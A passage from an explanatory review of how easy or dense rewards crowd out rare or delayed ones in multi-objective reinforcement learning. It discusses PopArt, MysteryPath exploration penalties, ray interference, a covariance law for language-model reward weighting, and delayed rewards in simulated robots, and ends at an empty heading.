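This stops the change of scale from disturbing what the critic has already learned. For example, if μ goes from 0 to 1 and σ from 1 to 2, a normalised prediction of 3 becomes (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which still converts back to 3 on the original scale.

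Hessel and colleagues scored each game so that random play gets 0 per cent and a human player gets 100. The table gives the agent's median score across the 57 games.

| Rewards | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Unclipped | 0.3% | 107.0% |

PopArt also gives the critic a separate output for each game, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, Hessel and colleagues trained an agent with separate outputs but no rescaling, and it did slightly worse than the original agent.

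The unclipped results show that differences in reward size can almost prevent learning on most of the games. The clipped results are better evidence about reward frequency, because clipping had already removed most of the differences in individual reward sizes. But a median can't show whether the games with rare rewards improved the most.

This method is harder to apply to several rewards in one task. Rescaling the returns of one Atari game doesn't change the best way to play it. But rescaling each reward channel before adding them up changes their relative weights, so a different policy may become the best. The same problem affects normalisation in language-model training. Rescaling also doesn't help with a reward the agent has never found, because all its returns are 0.

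In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for similar competition in simulated robots. They trained a robot arm on up to 50 manipulation tasks and a four-legged robot on 20 types of obstacle course, running many simulations at once. The updates for different tasks conflicted more in the critic than in the policy. On the 50 manipulation tasks, an algorithm that used whole-episode returns instead of a critic raised the success rate from 63 to 74 per cent. Running many simulations at once helps this algorithm because averaging over more episodes reduces the noise in whole-episode returns.

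Joshi and colleagues also compared dense and sparse rewards, and concluded that dense rewards make the critic harder to train on multiple tasks because reward sizes differ between tasks. Methods that reduce conflict between updates helped on some of the manipulation tasks, which had dense rewards, but made little difference on the obstacle courses.

This comparison doesn't show much about the effect of reward frequency. The two kinds of reward were used on different tasks, and the "sparse" one rewarded the robot for moving towards the next waypoint, so it could arrive at almost every step. Joshi and colleagues call it sparse because it doesn't reward intermediate skills such as jumping. The benefits of reducing conflict on the manipulation tasks were also inconsistent. On the 50-task set, one method raised the success rate from 63 to 75 per cent, while another lowered it to 60.

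Exploration seems to have been a bigger obstacle than conflict between objectives on the hard courses, where the robots became too cautious. Starting them on easy terrain and moving them to harder terrain once they had completed 80 per cent of a course raised their average progress from 54.5 to 68.1 per cent. The best method for reducing conflict raised it only to 56.0 per cent.

### How costs stop exploration

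Deep sea also gives the agent a penalty of 0.01/N for each move to the right. This hardly affects the best policy, which still gets a total reward of 0.99. But on a grid with 20 rows, an agent that moves at random loses an average of 0.005 per episode to the penalty, about 5,000 times the average of 0.000001 it gains from the treasure.

As *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) notes, moving left looks best everywhere until the agent has found the treasure. Learning from the penalty for moving right makes the treasure even harder to find. If the agent reduces its probability of moving right from 50 to 40 per cent, its chance of finding the treasure falls from one in a million to one in 91 million.

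Most agents would fail on a large deep sea grid even without the penalty, so deep sea doesn't show how much of the difficulty the penalty causes. Malegaonkar and colleagues ran the necessary comparison in a game called MysteryPath. The agent has 128 steps to follow an invisible path to a visible goal, which gives a reward of 1. If it steps off the path, it returns to the start. The path changes in every episode, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember what it has learned.

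Five types of memory network trained on the goal reward alone reached the goal in 14 to 20 per cent of episodes. With a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, all five success rates dropped to 0. The table shows the results for one of the five, GatedDeltaNet, with and without an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching places not yet visited in that episode.

| Reward | Success without bonus | Success with bonus |
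|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 17% | 63% |
| Goal, with a cost for each step off the path | 0% | 58% |
| Goal, with a tiny reward for revisiting squares | 2% | 62% |
| Goal, with 0.1 for each step of progress | 67% | 65% |

Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty for falling doesn't change the best policy, because falls are avoidable. An agent that doesn't know the path has to fall sometimes, but trying to reach the goal can still earn more than the 0 it would get by never leaving safe squares. When trained with the bonus, GatedDeltaNet fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of about 0.05. It reached the goal in 58 per cent of episodes. Even if it always did so on the last step, those successes would be worth about 0.3 after discounting.

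The combined reward therefore favoured going for the goal, and the network could sometimes learn to reach it from the goal reward alone. This is evidence of crowding out, although the goal was already hard to learn, as the 17 per cent success rate shows. The evidence is less clear for the GRU, because even with the bonus it reached the goal in only 17 per cent of episodes and fell 14 times per episode. Its rewards for success were therefore only slightly larger than its penalties for falling.

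Without the bonus, none of the agents facing the cost reached the goal in 20 million steps. They learned not to fall before they found the goal, so they never received the goal's reward and could not learn from it. They kept moving at random, but only among safe squares, and their critics correctly predicted returns of about 0. A designer who checked only the policy's randomness or the critic's accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

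Either of two exploration bonuses restored learning. Per step, one was 2.6 times as large as the penalty for a fall, and the other was 0.3 times as large. The bonus therefore doesn't have to exceed the penalty, as long as it gets the agent to try new places.

A similar penalty did little harm in another game, in which the agent sees an object and later has to choose the matching one at a junction. With a penalty of 1/845 per move, GatedDeltaNet's success rate fell from 76 to 68 per cent, a small change compared with the variation between runs. The penalty may have done little harm because a random choice at the junction is right half the time, so the agent soon finds the reward. This seems more likely than Malegaonkar and colleagues' explanation that the agent had nowhere to wait without a penalty, since they also describe an unpenalised action that would have let it wait.

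A penalty can even encourage exploration if the agent can avoid it only by reaching the goal. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports that finding the goal was no longer the main difficulty when the car received a penalty of 1 per step until it got out. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) explains that if all value estimates start at 0, such a penalty makes the actions the agent has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones.

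The energy penalty on a walking robot has the opposite effect, because standing still avoids most of it. Language models can also learn the easy part of a reward first. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs in which rewards for the length and form of the reasoning dominated training before the model had learned to solve the problems.

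An agent that stands still may also be following the best policy. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) considers simulated pedestrians whose reward is based on the energy they use. With a discount factor of 0.99, they earn the highest return by standing still. An exploration bonus might help them find their destinations, but once it was removed, they would still earn more by not moving.

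## How progress on easy rewards can reverse progress on hard ones

The penalized agents in MysteryPath never reached the goal, so they had no progress to lose. Training on several rewards can also undo progress an agent has already made. Suppose a robot occasionally reaches its goal. If training on the energy reward makes it move less, it reaches the goal less often, and its next batch of experience has fewer successes to learn from.

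This feedback loop affects on-policy algorithms, which learn only from what the current policy does. In supervised learning, the examples come from a fixed dataset, so a model sees the same number of examples of a task however badly it performs. But an on-policy agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets only one example of earning the reward.

### Ray interference

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies this loop in a very small model. The agent sees one of two equally frequent signals and picks one of two actions. It earns a reward of 1 for picking action 1 after signal 1 or action 2 after signal 2, and nothing otherwise. J₁ and J₂ are the agent's success rates on signals 1 and 2.

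The policy has one parameter for each signal and a third that they share. Raising the shared parameter makes action 1 more likely after both signals, which helps J₁ and hurts J₂. If training follows the average gradient of J₁ + J₂ in very small steps, the success rates change at these speeds:

speed of J₁ = a(2a − b) and speed of J₂ = b(2b − a),

where a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). The terms 2a² and 2b² are the progress each objective would make alone, and −ab is the interference through the shared parameter. The quantity a is small when J₁ is close to 1, because there is little left to learn. It is also small when J₁ is close to 0, because the agent rarely earns the reward.

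Suppose the agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time on signal 1 and 10 per cent on signal 2. Then a = 0.21 and b = 0.09, so J₁ rises at a speed of 0.069 while J₂ falls at 0.003. If the agent were trained on J₂ alone from the same point, J₂ would rise at 0.016. The two rewards are equally large, and the best policy earns both every time. Signal 1 dominates only because the agent starts out better at it, so this is a pure case of crowding out.

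When both success rates are low, the lower one falls if the higher one is more than about twice as large. If starting points near zero are spread evenly over all directions, about 59 per cent of them meet this condition. A frequent, easy reward can suppress a rare one even without a larger weight, as long as the agent starts to earn the easy one first.

The suppression ends once the agent has almost mastered the first objective, because a is then close to 0. The second objective can then improve, but only at a rate of about 2J₂², so the lower its success rate has fallen, the longer it takes to recover. At J₁ = 0.99 and J₂ = 0.01, the total J₁ + J₂ rises about 640 times more slowly than when both are 0.5. This looks like a plateau on a graph of total reward, so a designer might stop training and conclude that the agent can't learn the second objective.

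Schaul and colleagues show that the problem needs both the shared parameter and the feedback from behaviour to data. Without the shared parameter, neither objective pushes the other back. With supervised learning from the correct actions, which removes the feedback, interference can push back only the objective that is ahead. For example, if the success rates were 30 and 10 per cent, both would rise at a speed of about 0.1. In simulations that started from low success rates, about 20 per cent of on-policy runs went through a plateau where the total rose at a speed of 0.00001 or less. Removing either the shared parameter or the feedback eliminated the problem.

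With eight objectives, the agent typically learned about three before the first plateau and then most of the rest one at a time. Each plateau was much longer than the one before. One likely reason is that all the earlier stages had pushed the last objectives down, so they started from a far lower level than at the beginning of training.

They suggest plotting each objective separately and looking for one that stalls while others improve and then picks up later. The plots should show individual runs, because averaging smooths out plateaus. If plateaus disappear when the agent learns from a fixed set of data, or when each objective has its own network, ray interference was probably the cause.

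The exact results apply only to this small model. Schaul and colleagues suggest that ray interference might explain plateaus in Atari games such as *Ms Pac-Man*, where the player must learn both to avoid ghosts and to eat them, but they don't test this. They also point out that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, perhaps because learning one skill often helps with another.

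Language models show a similar pattern across training problems. In *POPE* (2026), a model trained on one easy problem and one unrelated hard problem improved on the easy one, while progress on the hard one stalled. Using a closely related easy problem helped slightly, but the hard one still improved slowly. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that learning some problems can make a model worse at others, and that training concentrates on problems the model already solves often. It proposes training only on problems with low success rates. Both papers study competition between problems, so they are only indirect evidence of competition between reward channels.

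### The covariance law

Ray interference depends on shared parameters. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) derive a condition that depends only on how often a model gives each kind of response and how those responses score.

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability of response y and s(y) its combined score. The derivation assumes an ideal update that raises the average score while keeping the new policy close to the old one. This update multiplies each probability by exp(η·s(y)), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For small η, exp(ηs) is about 1 + ηs, which gives

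p′(y) ≈ p(y)[1 + η(s(y) − s̄)],

where s̄ is the average score. Responses that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying by one objective's reward r(y) and adding up over all responses gives the change in that objective:

change in average r ≈ η Σ p(y) r(y)(s(y) − s̄) = η Cov(r, s).

To first order, then, an objective improves if its reward covaries positively with the combined score under the current policy, and gets worse if the covariance is negative. When the score is a weighted sum, the covariance for objective i is

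wᵢVar(rᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼCov(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The first term is the objective's own contribution. For a reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns with probability q, the variance is q(1 − q), so a rare reward contributes very little.

Suppose one response in 100 is correct, half are short, and one in 1,000 is both. The score adds 1 for a correct response and either 1 or 3 for a short one.

| Response | Share | Score with equal weights | Score with weight 3 on shortness |
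|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 0.1% | 2 | 4 |
| Correct and long | 0.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 49.9% | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong and long | 49.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 1.51 |

The variance of correctness is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and its covariance with shortness is 0.001 − 0.01 × 0.5 = −0.004. With equal weights, correctness changes by 0.0099 − 0.004 = +0.0059 per unit of step size. With a weight of 3 on shortness, it changes by 0.0099 − 3 × 0.004 = −0.0021. The change is negative for any weight above about 2.5. Nine out of ten correct responses are long, and with a weight of 3 those responses score below average, so training makes them rarer.

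Even with equal weights, shortness improves about 40 times as fast as correctness, because its variance is 0.25.

The model would recover from this fall if it could apply the ideal update indefinitely. With a weight of 3 on shortness, correctness drops from 1 per cent to about 0.74 per cent and then climbs towards 100 per cent, because a response that is both correct and short has the highest score. But a real model learns from samples. If it samples 16 responses to a prompt, the chance that at least one is both correct and short is 1.6 per cent at the start. It may therefore learn to give short, wrong answers before it samples a short, correct one.

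Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a simpler case that has only two responses, one good and one bad for a given objective. Each update changes the log-odds of the bad response by η(s_bad − s_good). If a correct but long response scores 1 and a short but wrong one scores 3, then with η at 0.1 the log-odds of the wrong response rise by 0.2 per update. Starting from even odds, the model gives the wrong response 88 per cent of the time after 10 updates and 98 per cent after 20.

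Here correctness never recovers, because the model has no response that is both correct and short, and the wrong answer gets the highest combined score. In the larger example, the highest score goes to a response the model hardly ever gives. Both cases start with a negative covariance, so we can't tell from its sign whether the weights are wrong or the model has failed to find the best response.

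### Accuracy, conciseness and clarity

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness (using few tokens) and clarity (explicit step-by-step reasoning). They found that the models learned conciseness quickly, while accuracy took much longer.

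Lu and Jiang used the same three objectives to compare nine existing ways of combining rewards or their gradients, and a new one of their own. In their main comparison, they trained three small models on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, with 60 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly below its peak while another improved.

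By this definition, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell each time. Eighteen of these runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, which each have 1.5 billion parameters. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, the plain weighted sum reduced accuracy, and one method failed to learn. Results were similar with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that limits the size of each update, with interference in 21 of 30 runs.

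Unstable training explains some of the fall in accuracy, but adding the other rewards made the fall more than twice as large. Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone, three times with different seeds. Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak in these runs, compared with 0.141 when the model was trained on the weighted sum of all three rewards. Final accuracy averaged 0.535 in the accuracy-only runs and was 0.359 with the weighted sum.

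This is the second of the two tests described earlier, and it shows that the model could have become more accurate than it did. The more accurate policy might not have earned a higher combined reward, since a model trained on accuracy alone isn't rewarded for being concise or clear. Accuracy under the weighted sum still ended 0.34 above its starting level, so the other rewards reversed only part of the model's progress.

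The effect also appeared in other tasks. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT, a version already tuned to follow instructions, learned to write short programs, the programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. They became more faithful to the source, but their coverage of its content fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

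### Whether the gradients conflict

Researchers often look for competition between objectives by measuring the cosine similarity of their gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Lu and Jiang claim that interference appears even when the objectives don't strongly conflict by this measure. In an earlier version of their paper, they went further and said there was no conflicting behaviour, reporting cosines that were mostly at or above zero and approached zero during training.

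The stronger claim can't be the full explanation. If no pair of exact gradients had a negative cosine, a small enough step on a weighted sum could not lower any objective to first order. The weaker claim is possible because cosine similarity ignores gradient size. In the example of correct and short responses, suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter for each of the four kinds of response. The cosine between the two gradients is then only −0.02, which suggests almost no conflict, but the gradient for shortness is 31 times as long. Under ordinary gradient ascent, a weight above about 1.6 on shortness makes correctness fall.

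The covariance law didn't predict the main result either. On MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance with the score on fewer than 1 per cent of training prompts, but test accuracy under the weighted sum fell from 0.50 to 0.36. The sign of the covariance also didn't predict the collapse in summary coverage. It was a better predictor on an instruction-following test, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42 per cent of prompts and fell by 0.04, though this was only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

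Lu and Jiang attribute the failures to the law covering only a single update. That seems incomplete, because if every update raised accuracy, many updates together would too. Other assumptions may matter more. The law treats each prompt separately, but a real model shares its parameters across prompts, so training on one can change its answers to another, the kind of interference Schaul and colleagues describe. The law also concerns the prompts the model trains on, while the reported accuracy is for about 100 test problems. A model that memorised its about 300 training problems could lose test accuracy without any negative covariance.

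### Changing the weights during training

If one reward is much easier to learn than another, fixed weights may be a poor choice. Lu and colleagues tested two ways to adjust rewards during training. One multiplies all the rewards by a factor between 0.5 and 2, based on how much the latest version of the model adds to the hypervolume of earlier versions. The factor is larger when the model has found a new trade-off, but it doesn't change the balance between objectives. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, which should cancel the factor. Some of the differences reported for GRPO, such as an accuracy of 0.850 instead of 0.832, may therefore be due to chance.

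The other method does change the balance. After each batch, it multiplies the weight of objective i by an amount that grows exponentially with

Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · (∇J₁ + ∇J₂ + … + ∇J_K),

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, the weight on conciseness soon settled near 0.2 and the weight on accuracy kept growing. With the algorithm REINFORCE, the best trade-offs from each run had an average accuracy of 0.802, compared with 0.755 to 0.764 for three sets of fixed weights, and the responses were also shorter and clearer. With GRPO, accuracy was about the same as with fixed weights, but responses averaged 650 tokens instead of more than 830.

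However, Iᵢ is also the speed at which objective i improves when all the weights are equal, so the rule gives more weight to the objectives already improving fastest. In the two-signal model, with success rates of 30 and 10 per cent, it would move weight from the second objective to the first. It would also move weight away from a rare reward the agent had never earned, because that reward's gradient is zero. The rule helped accuracy on Qwen3-8B because accuracy still had a strong gradient there. When Lu and Jiang applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Base, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51.

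Their own method, COVER, gives more weight to objectives that are falling behind. For each objective, it tracks a running average c of the covariance between the objective's reward and the weight the training algorithm gives each response. If c is below a target c*, COVER raises the logarithm of the objective's weight in proportion to c* − c. Otherwise it leaves the objective's weight unchanged. COVER needs only the rewards and the response weights, so it avoids the extra computation of a separate gradient for each objective.

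On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a covariance target of 0.15 for accuracy did no better than fixed equal weights. A target of 0.40 raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and reduced the decline after the peak from 0.149 to 0.101, averaged over three runs. But with targets of 0.20 or more, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. At 0.40, that weight reached 74 per cent of the total. The improvement probably came from this steady increase rather than from detecting when accuracy needed more weight.

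Accuracy rose by 0.077, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, so the sum of the two rewards fell slightly. Under the original equal weights, the shorter, less accurate answers may therefore have been the better choice. A designer who thinks accuracy matters more could give it more weight from the start or use COVER to increase its weight gradually.

COVER worked best when an objective declined slowly. For short programs, the pass rate fell by 0.090 with COVER instead of 0.141, again with some loss of conciseness. COVER did not stop the summaries from collapsing. On GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems where accuracy and clarity already improved together, it reached an accuracy of 0.830, close to the weighted sum's 0.848.

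### Why some models avoid the problem

Model size doesn't seem to explain why Qwen3-1.7B-Base did so much better than the Qwen2.5 models. Of the five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that Lu and Jiang tested, only Qwen3-8B-Base kept its accuracy.

They suggest that training stalls more easily on some models than on others. Let V be the average combined score and V* its best possible value. Their analysis looks for a positive number μ such that

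½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V* − V).

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It means the gradient is large whenever the score is far from its best value, so training can't stall at a poor policy. Their lower bound for μ increases with the odds p*/(1 − p*), where p* is the probability the model already gives to the best response. It also increases with that response's score and with how much its tokens' gradient contributions reinforce each other. The bound subtracts a term for the influence of all other responses.

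This bound is probably too weak to explain the difference between the models, because it depends on the probability of one exact response. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of less than one in a billion. The bound would then be negative for almost any language model and guarantee nothing. As Lu and Jiang acknowledge, even a large μ only means that the combined score keeps improving, which can happen while accuracy falls.

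It is still plausible that the starting policy matters, and the covariance law gives a simpler explanation of why. In the earlier example, only one in ten correct responses was short. If half of them had been short, the covariance between correctness and shortness would have been zero, and rewarding shortness at any weight would not have reduced correctness to first order. Qwen3 may already give short, correct answers more often than Qwen2.5 does. A designer could check this before training by sampling responses and comparing the lengths of the correct and incorrect ones.

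## Experiments with simulated robots

In the language-model experiments above, all the rewards arrived together at the end of each response, so the results can't show whether a reward's timing matters. To test this, van der Knaap and colleagues delayed one reward in each of four robot tasks without changing its undiscounted total. The robots are a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, the half-cheetah and a jointed swimmer, all simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. Each robot earns a reward for moving forwards and is penalised for the energy its motors use. The hopper also earns a reward for jumping high. In the main experiment, the forward reward came as a single total at the end of the episode, while the other rewards stayed dense.

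The agents learned with CAPQL, an algorithm that trains one network for all choices of weights. The network takes the weights as an input, so a user can get a fast policy or an economical one by changing the weights. After ten trials per task, van der Knaap and colleagues scored the resulting policies by hypervolume and by expected utility, which is the best weighted return among the policies, averaged over many choices of weights.

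| Robot | Hypervolume, dense | Hypervolume, delayed | Change | Utility, dense | Utility, delayed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.0 million | 8.4 million | −35% | 129.0 | 97.6 | −24% |
| Walker | 42,100 | 33,400 | −21% | 107.6 | 82.1 | −24% |
| Half-cheetah | 17,000 | 9,700 | −43% | 81.3 | −1.5 | all lost |
| Swimmer | 12,100 | 10,900 | −10% | 9.4 | 4.1 | −56% |

Van der Knaap and colleagues describe the falls in hypervolume as 20 to 40 per cent, but the swimmer's fell by only 10 per cent, even though it lost more than half its expected utility. The percentage fall in hypervolume is small because the reference point of −100 gives even a motionless swimmer a hypervolume of 10,000. Learning to swim added only 2,100 with dense rewards and 900 with the delayed reward, a drop of 57 per cent, which is close to the drop in utility. By the same calculation, the half-cheetah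 lost everything it had gained over standing still.

The hopper's 35 per cent drop in hypervolume isn't directly comparable with the walker's 21 per cent either. Hypervolume multiplies the objectives together, and the hopper has three objectives while the walker has two, so similar losses on each objective produce a larger drop for the hopper. Measured by expected utility, both robots lost about 24 per cent.

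### Why the agents neglected forward motion

The half-cheetah's scores are those of a robot that barely moves. If its losses on the two objectives add up to 3, its hypervolume is about 9,700 and its expected utility is −1.5. If the set had also included one decent runner with returns of (60, −40), the expected utility would have risen to about 17, because it is calculated from the best policy for each choice of weights. One such runner in one of the ten trials would have made the average positive. So it seems that no choice of weights led to useful running in any trial, even when forward motion had nearly all the weight.

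If forward motion has all the weight, the energy cost doesn't affect the combined reward, so it can't make standing still the better choice. The simplest explanation for the failure at those weights is that the delayed reward is hard to learn even on its own.

However, this isn't quite the same as training on the delayed reward alone. CAPQL uses one network for all weights and learns from stored experience collected under all of them, so what the network learns about saving energy could affect its behaviour even when energy has no weight. CAPQL also gives the agent a small bonus at every step for acting randomly, which is a dense reward. Van der Knaap and colleagues don't report an agent trained only on the delayed forward reward, so their results can't separate ordinary sparse-reward difficulty from crowding out.

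At less extreme weights, the combined reward may really have favoured standing still. Van der Knaap and colleagues don't give their discount factor, but they left unlisted settings at their defaults. The default in a public implementation, MORL-Baselines' *Concave-Augmented Pareto Q-Learning (CAPQL)*, is 0.99. An episode of Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* lasts 1,000 steps, so with that discount factor, a reward at the end of an episode counts for about 0.00004 of its value at the start.

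Suppose a half-cheetah receives 2 per step for running and is penalized 1 per step for energy use, and the two objectives have equal weights. With dense rewards, the discounted forward return is 200 and the discounted energy penalty is 100, so running scores 50 and standing still scores 0. If the whole forward reward of 2,000 comes at the end of the episode, its discounted value at the start is only 0.09, and running scores about −50. At the start of the episode, running then scores higher than standing still only if forward motion has more than 99.9 per cent of the weight.

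With equal weights, the reward for a stride is close enough to outweigh its energy penalty during the last 69 steps of the episode. But the half-cheetah observes only its joint positions and speeds, so it can't detect when those steps begin.

Delaying the reward this way therefore also reduces its effective weight. The reduction would be much smaller in the versions with random releases. If the probability of a release is 10 per cent at each step, the average wait is nine steps, and the reward keeps about 92 per cent of its value after discounting. When the reward comes only at the end of a 1,000-step episode, it keeps an average of 10 per cent. This may explain the sharp decline reported when the reward becomes extremely sparse.

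The hopper and walker may have done better because their episodes can be much shorter. According to Gymnasium's documentation, a hopper's episode usually ends early if it falls. An untrained hopper that falls after 50 steps receives its forward total at that point, when discounting has removed only about 40 per cent of the value. The half-cheetah and swimmer, which lost the largest shares of their utility, receive theirs only after the full 1,000 steps, even at the start of training.

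But early endings can also make a delayed forward reward favour falling over. Suppose a hopper earns 1 per step on the forward channel and receives the total when the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, that total is worth 37 at the first step if the hopper falls after 100 steps, but only 0.04 if it stays up for 1,000. The hopper's dense rewards may offset this.

### Delaying the energy cost instead

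If the delay itself causes the neglect, agents should neglect energy when its cost is delayed. Van der Knaap and colleagues tested this by reversing the setup, with a delayed energy cost and a dense forward reward.

| Robot | Change in hypervolume | Utility, all dense | Utility, energy cost delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −8% | 129.0 | 124.8 |
| Walker | −25% | 107.6 | 86.0 |
| Half-cheetah | −100% | 81.3 | −101.5 |
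| Swimmer | −13% | 9.4 | 1.5 |

The half-cheetah's energy return can easily fall below the reference point of −100, and a policy for which this happens adds no hypervolume. MO-Gymnasium's *mo halfcheetah* describes a version of the task in which the robot has six motors that take commands between −1 and 1. If the penalty for each motor is the square of its command, running all six at full power gives a penalty of 6 per step, so the return can fall below −100 within 17 steps.

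The expected utility of −101.5 suggests that the agent never learned to keep still, even when saving energy had nearly all the weight. A policy that hardly moved would have scored about 0 for every choice of weights and raised the average to about 0 or above. The hypervolume can't show this failure. The half-cheetah can save energy just by not using its motors, which isn't a difficult skill to discover. The failure at those weights is therefore more likely to come from credit assignment than from a lack of exploration.

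The main experiment gave similar results with a second algorithm, GPI-PD. Delaying the forward reward reduced hypervolume by 59 per cent on the hopper, 46 per cent on the walker, 44 per cent on the half-cheetah and 9 per cent on the swimmer. The half-cheetah's expected utility fell from 164.8 to −1.3. The problem is therefore not specific to CAPQL, though both algorithms have to learn behaviour for many choices of weights.

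### Rebuilding the missing reward

Van der Knaap and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains a network to estimate how much of the delayed total each step earned. They start by running a random policy and recording its states, actions, dense rewards and final totals. The network receives the state, action and dense rewards at each step and predicts that step's share of the delayed reward. Its training loss for an episode is

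(sum of the predictions − actual total)².

Comparing episodes helps the network find the right shares. Suppose one episode has 600 steps of running and 400 of lying still, with a total reward of 600. Another has 200 steps of running and 800 of lying still, with a total reward of 200. If the reward for each step depends only on whether the robot is running or lying still, the only values that fit both totals are 1 for running and 0 for lying still.

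The agent then trains on the original dense rewards and these predictions, which replace the delayed reward. From time to time, van der Knaap and colleagues collect episodes from the improved policy and use them to update the network. They train several networks to make the predictions more stable.

PRISM also adds a symmetry penalty to the policy's training loss. The penalty applies when reversing the signs of the joint angles and speeds in a state doesn't also reverse the policy's action. It is meant to let a robot that has learned to bend a leg reuse that experience to learn how to straighten it.

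The table shows the expected utility with dense rewards, PRISM and three altered versions of PRISM. The version with an even spread gives every step an equal share of the episode's total reward. The version with a random spread gives the steps random shares that add up to the same total. Both versions keep the symmetry penalty.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
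| Dense rewards | 129.0 | 107.6 | 81.3 | 9.4 |
| PRISM | 147.4 | 120.4 | 89.9 | 9.4 |
| PRISM without the symmetry penalty | 137.9 | 112.8 | 71.1 | 9.4 |
| Even spread | 135.2 | 116.7 | −1.3 | 4.4 |
| Random spread | 65.2 | 16.5 | −10.5 | 3.8 |

PRISM recovered the performance lost to the delay on every robot. Van der Knaap and colleagues emphasise that it also beat the agents with dense rewards, by up to 32 per cent in hypervolume. But those agents trained without the symmetry penalty, which might have helped them just as much. In the fairer comparison, with the penalty removed from PRISM, its utility was about 7 per cent higher than that of the dense-reward agents on the hopper and 5 per cent higher on the walker, but 13 per cent lower on the half-cheetah and about the same on the swimmer. So the network roughly replaces the missing reward, but there is little evidence that it improves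 on the original.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The half-cheetah's utility was 89.9 ± 15.3 with PRISM and 81.3 ± 21.9 with dense rewards. Van der Knaap and colleagues call these margins standard deviations in one place and standard errors in another, which differ by a factor of about three with ten trials. On either reading, the difference in utility is too small to show that PRISM did better. Van der Knaap and colleagues also tuned PRISM for rewards that come only at the end of the episode, and chose a different strength of symmetry penalty for each robot.

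Discounting of the delayed reward can't fully explain why the half-cheetah failed, because its utility stayed at −1.3 even when the reward was spread evenly over the episode. For a robot that runs steadily, an even spread gives the same reward at each step as the original dense reward, so running is worth as much as before and discounting no longer favours standing still. But an even spread doesn't show which steps earned the total. If the robot takes one good stride in a poor episode, the reward for that stride is divided among 1,000 steps.

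The hopper and walker did well with an even spread, probably because their forward channel includes a constant bonus for staying upright, which the half-cheetah doesn't get. In Gymnasium, the original hopper's reward is this bonus plus the forward reward, minus the energy cost. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper* recovers that reward with weights of 1 for the forward channel, 0 for height and 0.001 for energy, which works only if the forward channel includes the bonus. *MO-Walker2D*, also from MO-Gymnasium, uses the same weights for forward motion and energy. An even spread gives each step the right share of a constant bonus, so these agents could learn to stay upright without learning which strides moved them forwards.

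This also means that, for the hopper and walker, the original experiment delayed at least part of the reward for staying upright as well as the reward for running. Some of the lost utility may therefore come from worse balance.

The random spread did more harm than the delay. Van der Knaap and colleagues drew a number between −1 and 1 for each step and divided it by the sum of all the numbers. Over 1,000 steps, the positive and negative numbers mostly cancel, so the sum is small. A typical step therefore receives nearly 30 times an even share, often with the wrong sign.

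Removing other parts of PRISM mattered less. Without the additional predictions from later episodes, utility was 145.9 on the hopper and 92.7 on the half-cheetah, about the same as with the full method, so training the network only on random movements was good enough. Leaving the dense rewards out of the network's inputs also did little harm, with a utility of 134.7 on the hopper and 82.2 on the half-cheetah. Removing the network's residual blocks, which let later layers correct earlier predictions, lowered utility to 128.4 on the hopper and 73.1 on the half-cheetah.

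These results suggest that the missing reward was easy to reconstruct. The forward reward depends mainly on the robot's speed, and the energy penalty depends on the motor commands. The network receives both as inputs. PRISM handled the delayed energy penalty nearly as well, with a half-cheetah utility of 76.5. The experiments don't include a reward that depends on a rare event that random movement never causes. With such a reward, every recorded total would be zero and the network would have nothing to learn from.

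Van der Knaap and colleagues justify the residual blocks with a theorem about a reward formula that speeds up learning without changing the best policy. But the network's training loss doesn't require its predictions to follow that formula, so the guarantee doesn't apply to PRISM. They also prove that restricting an agent to symmetric policies can't make its set of possible policies more complex. This restriction may help an agent generalise, but the proof doesn't show that dense rewards crowd out sparse ones.

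### Rewards with a threshold

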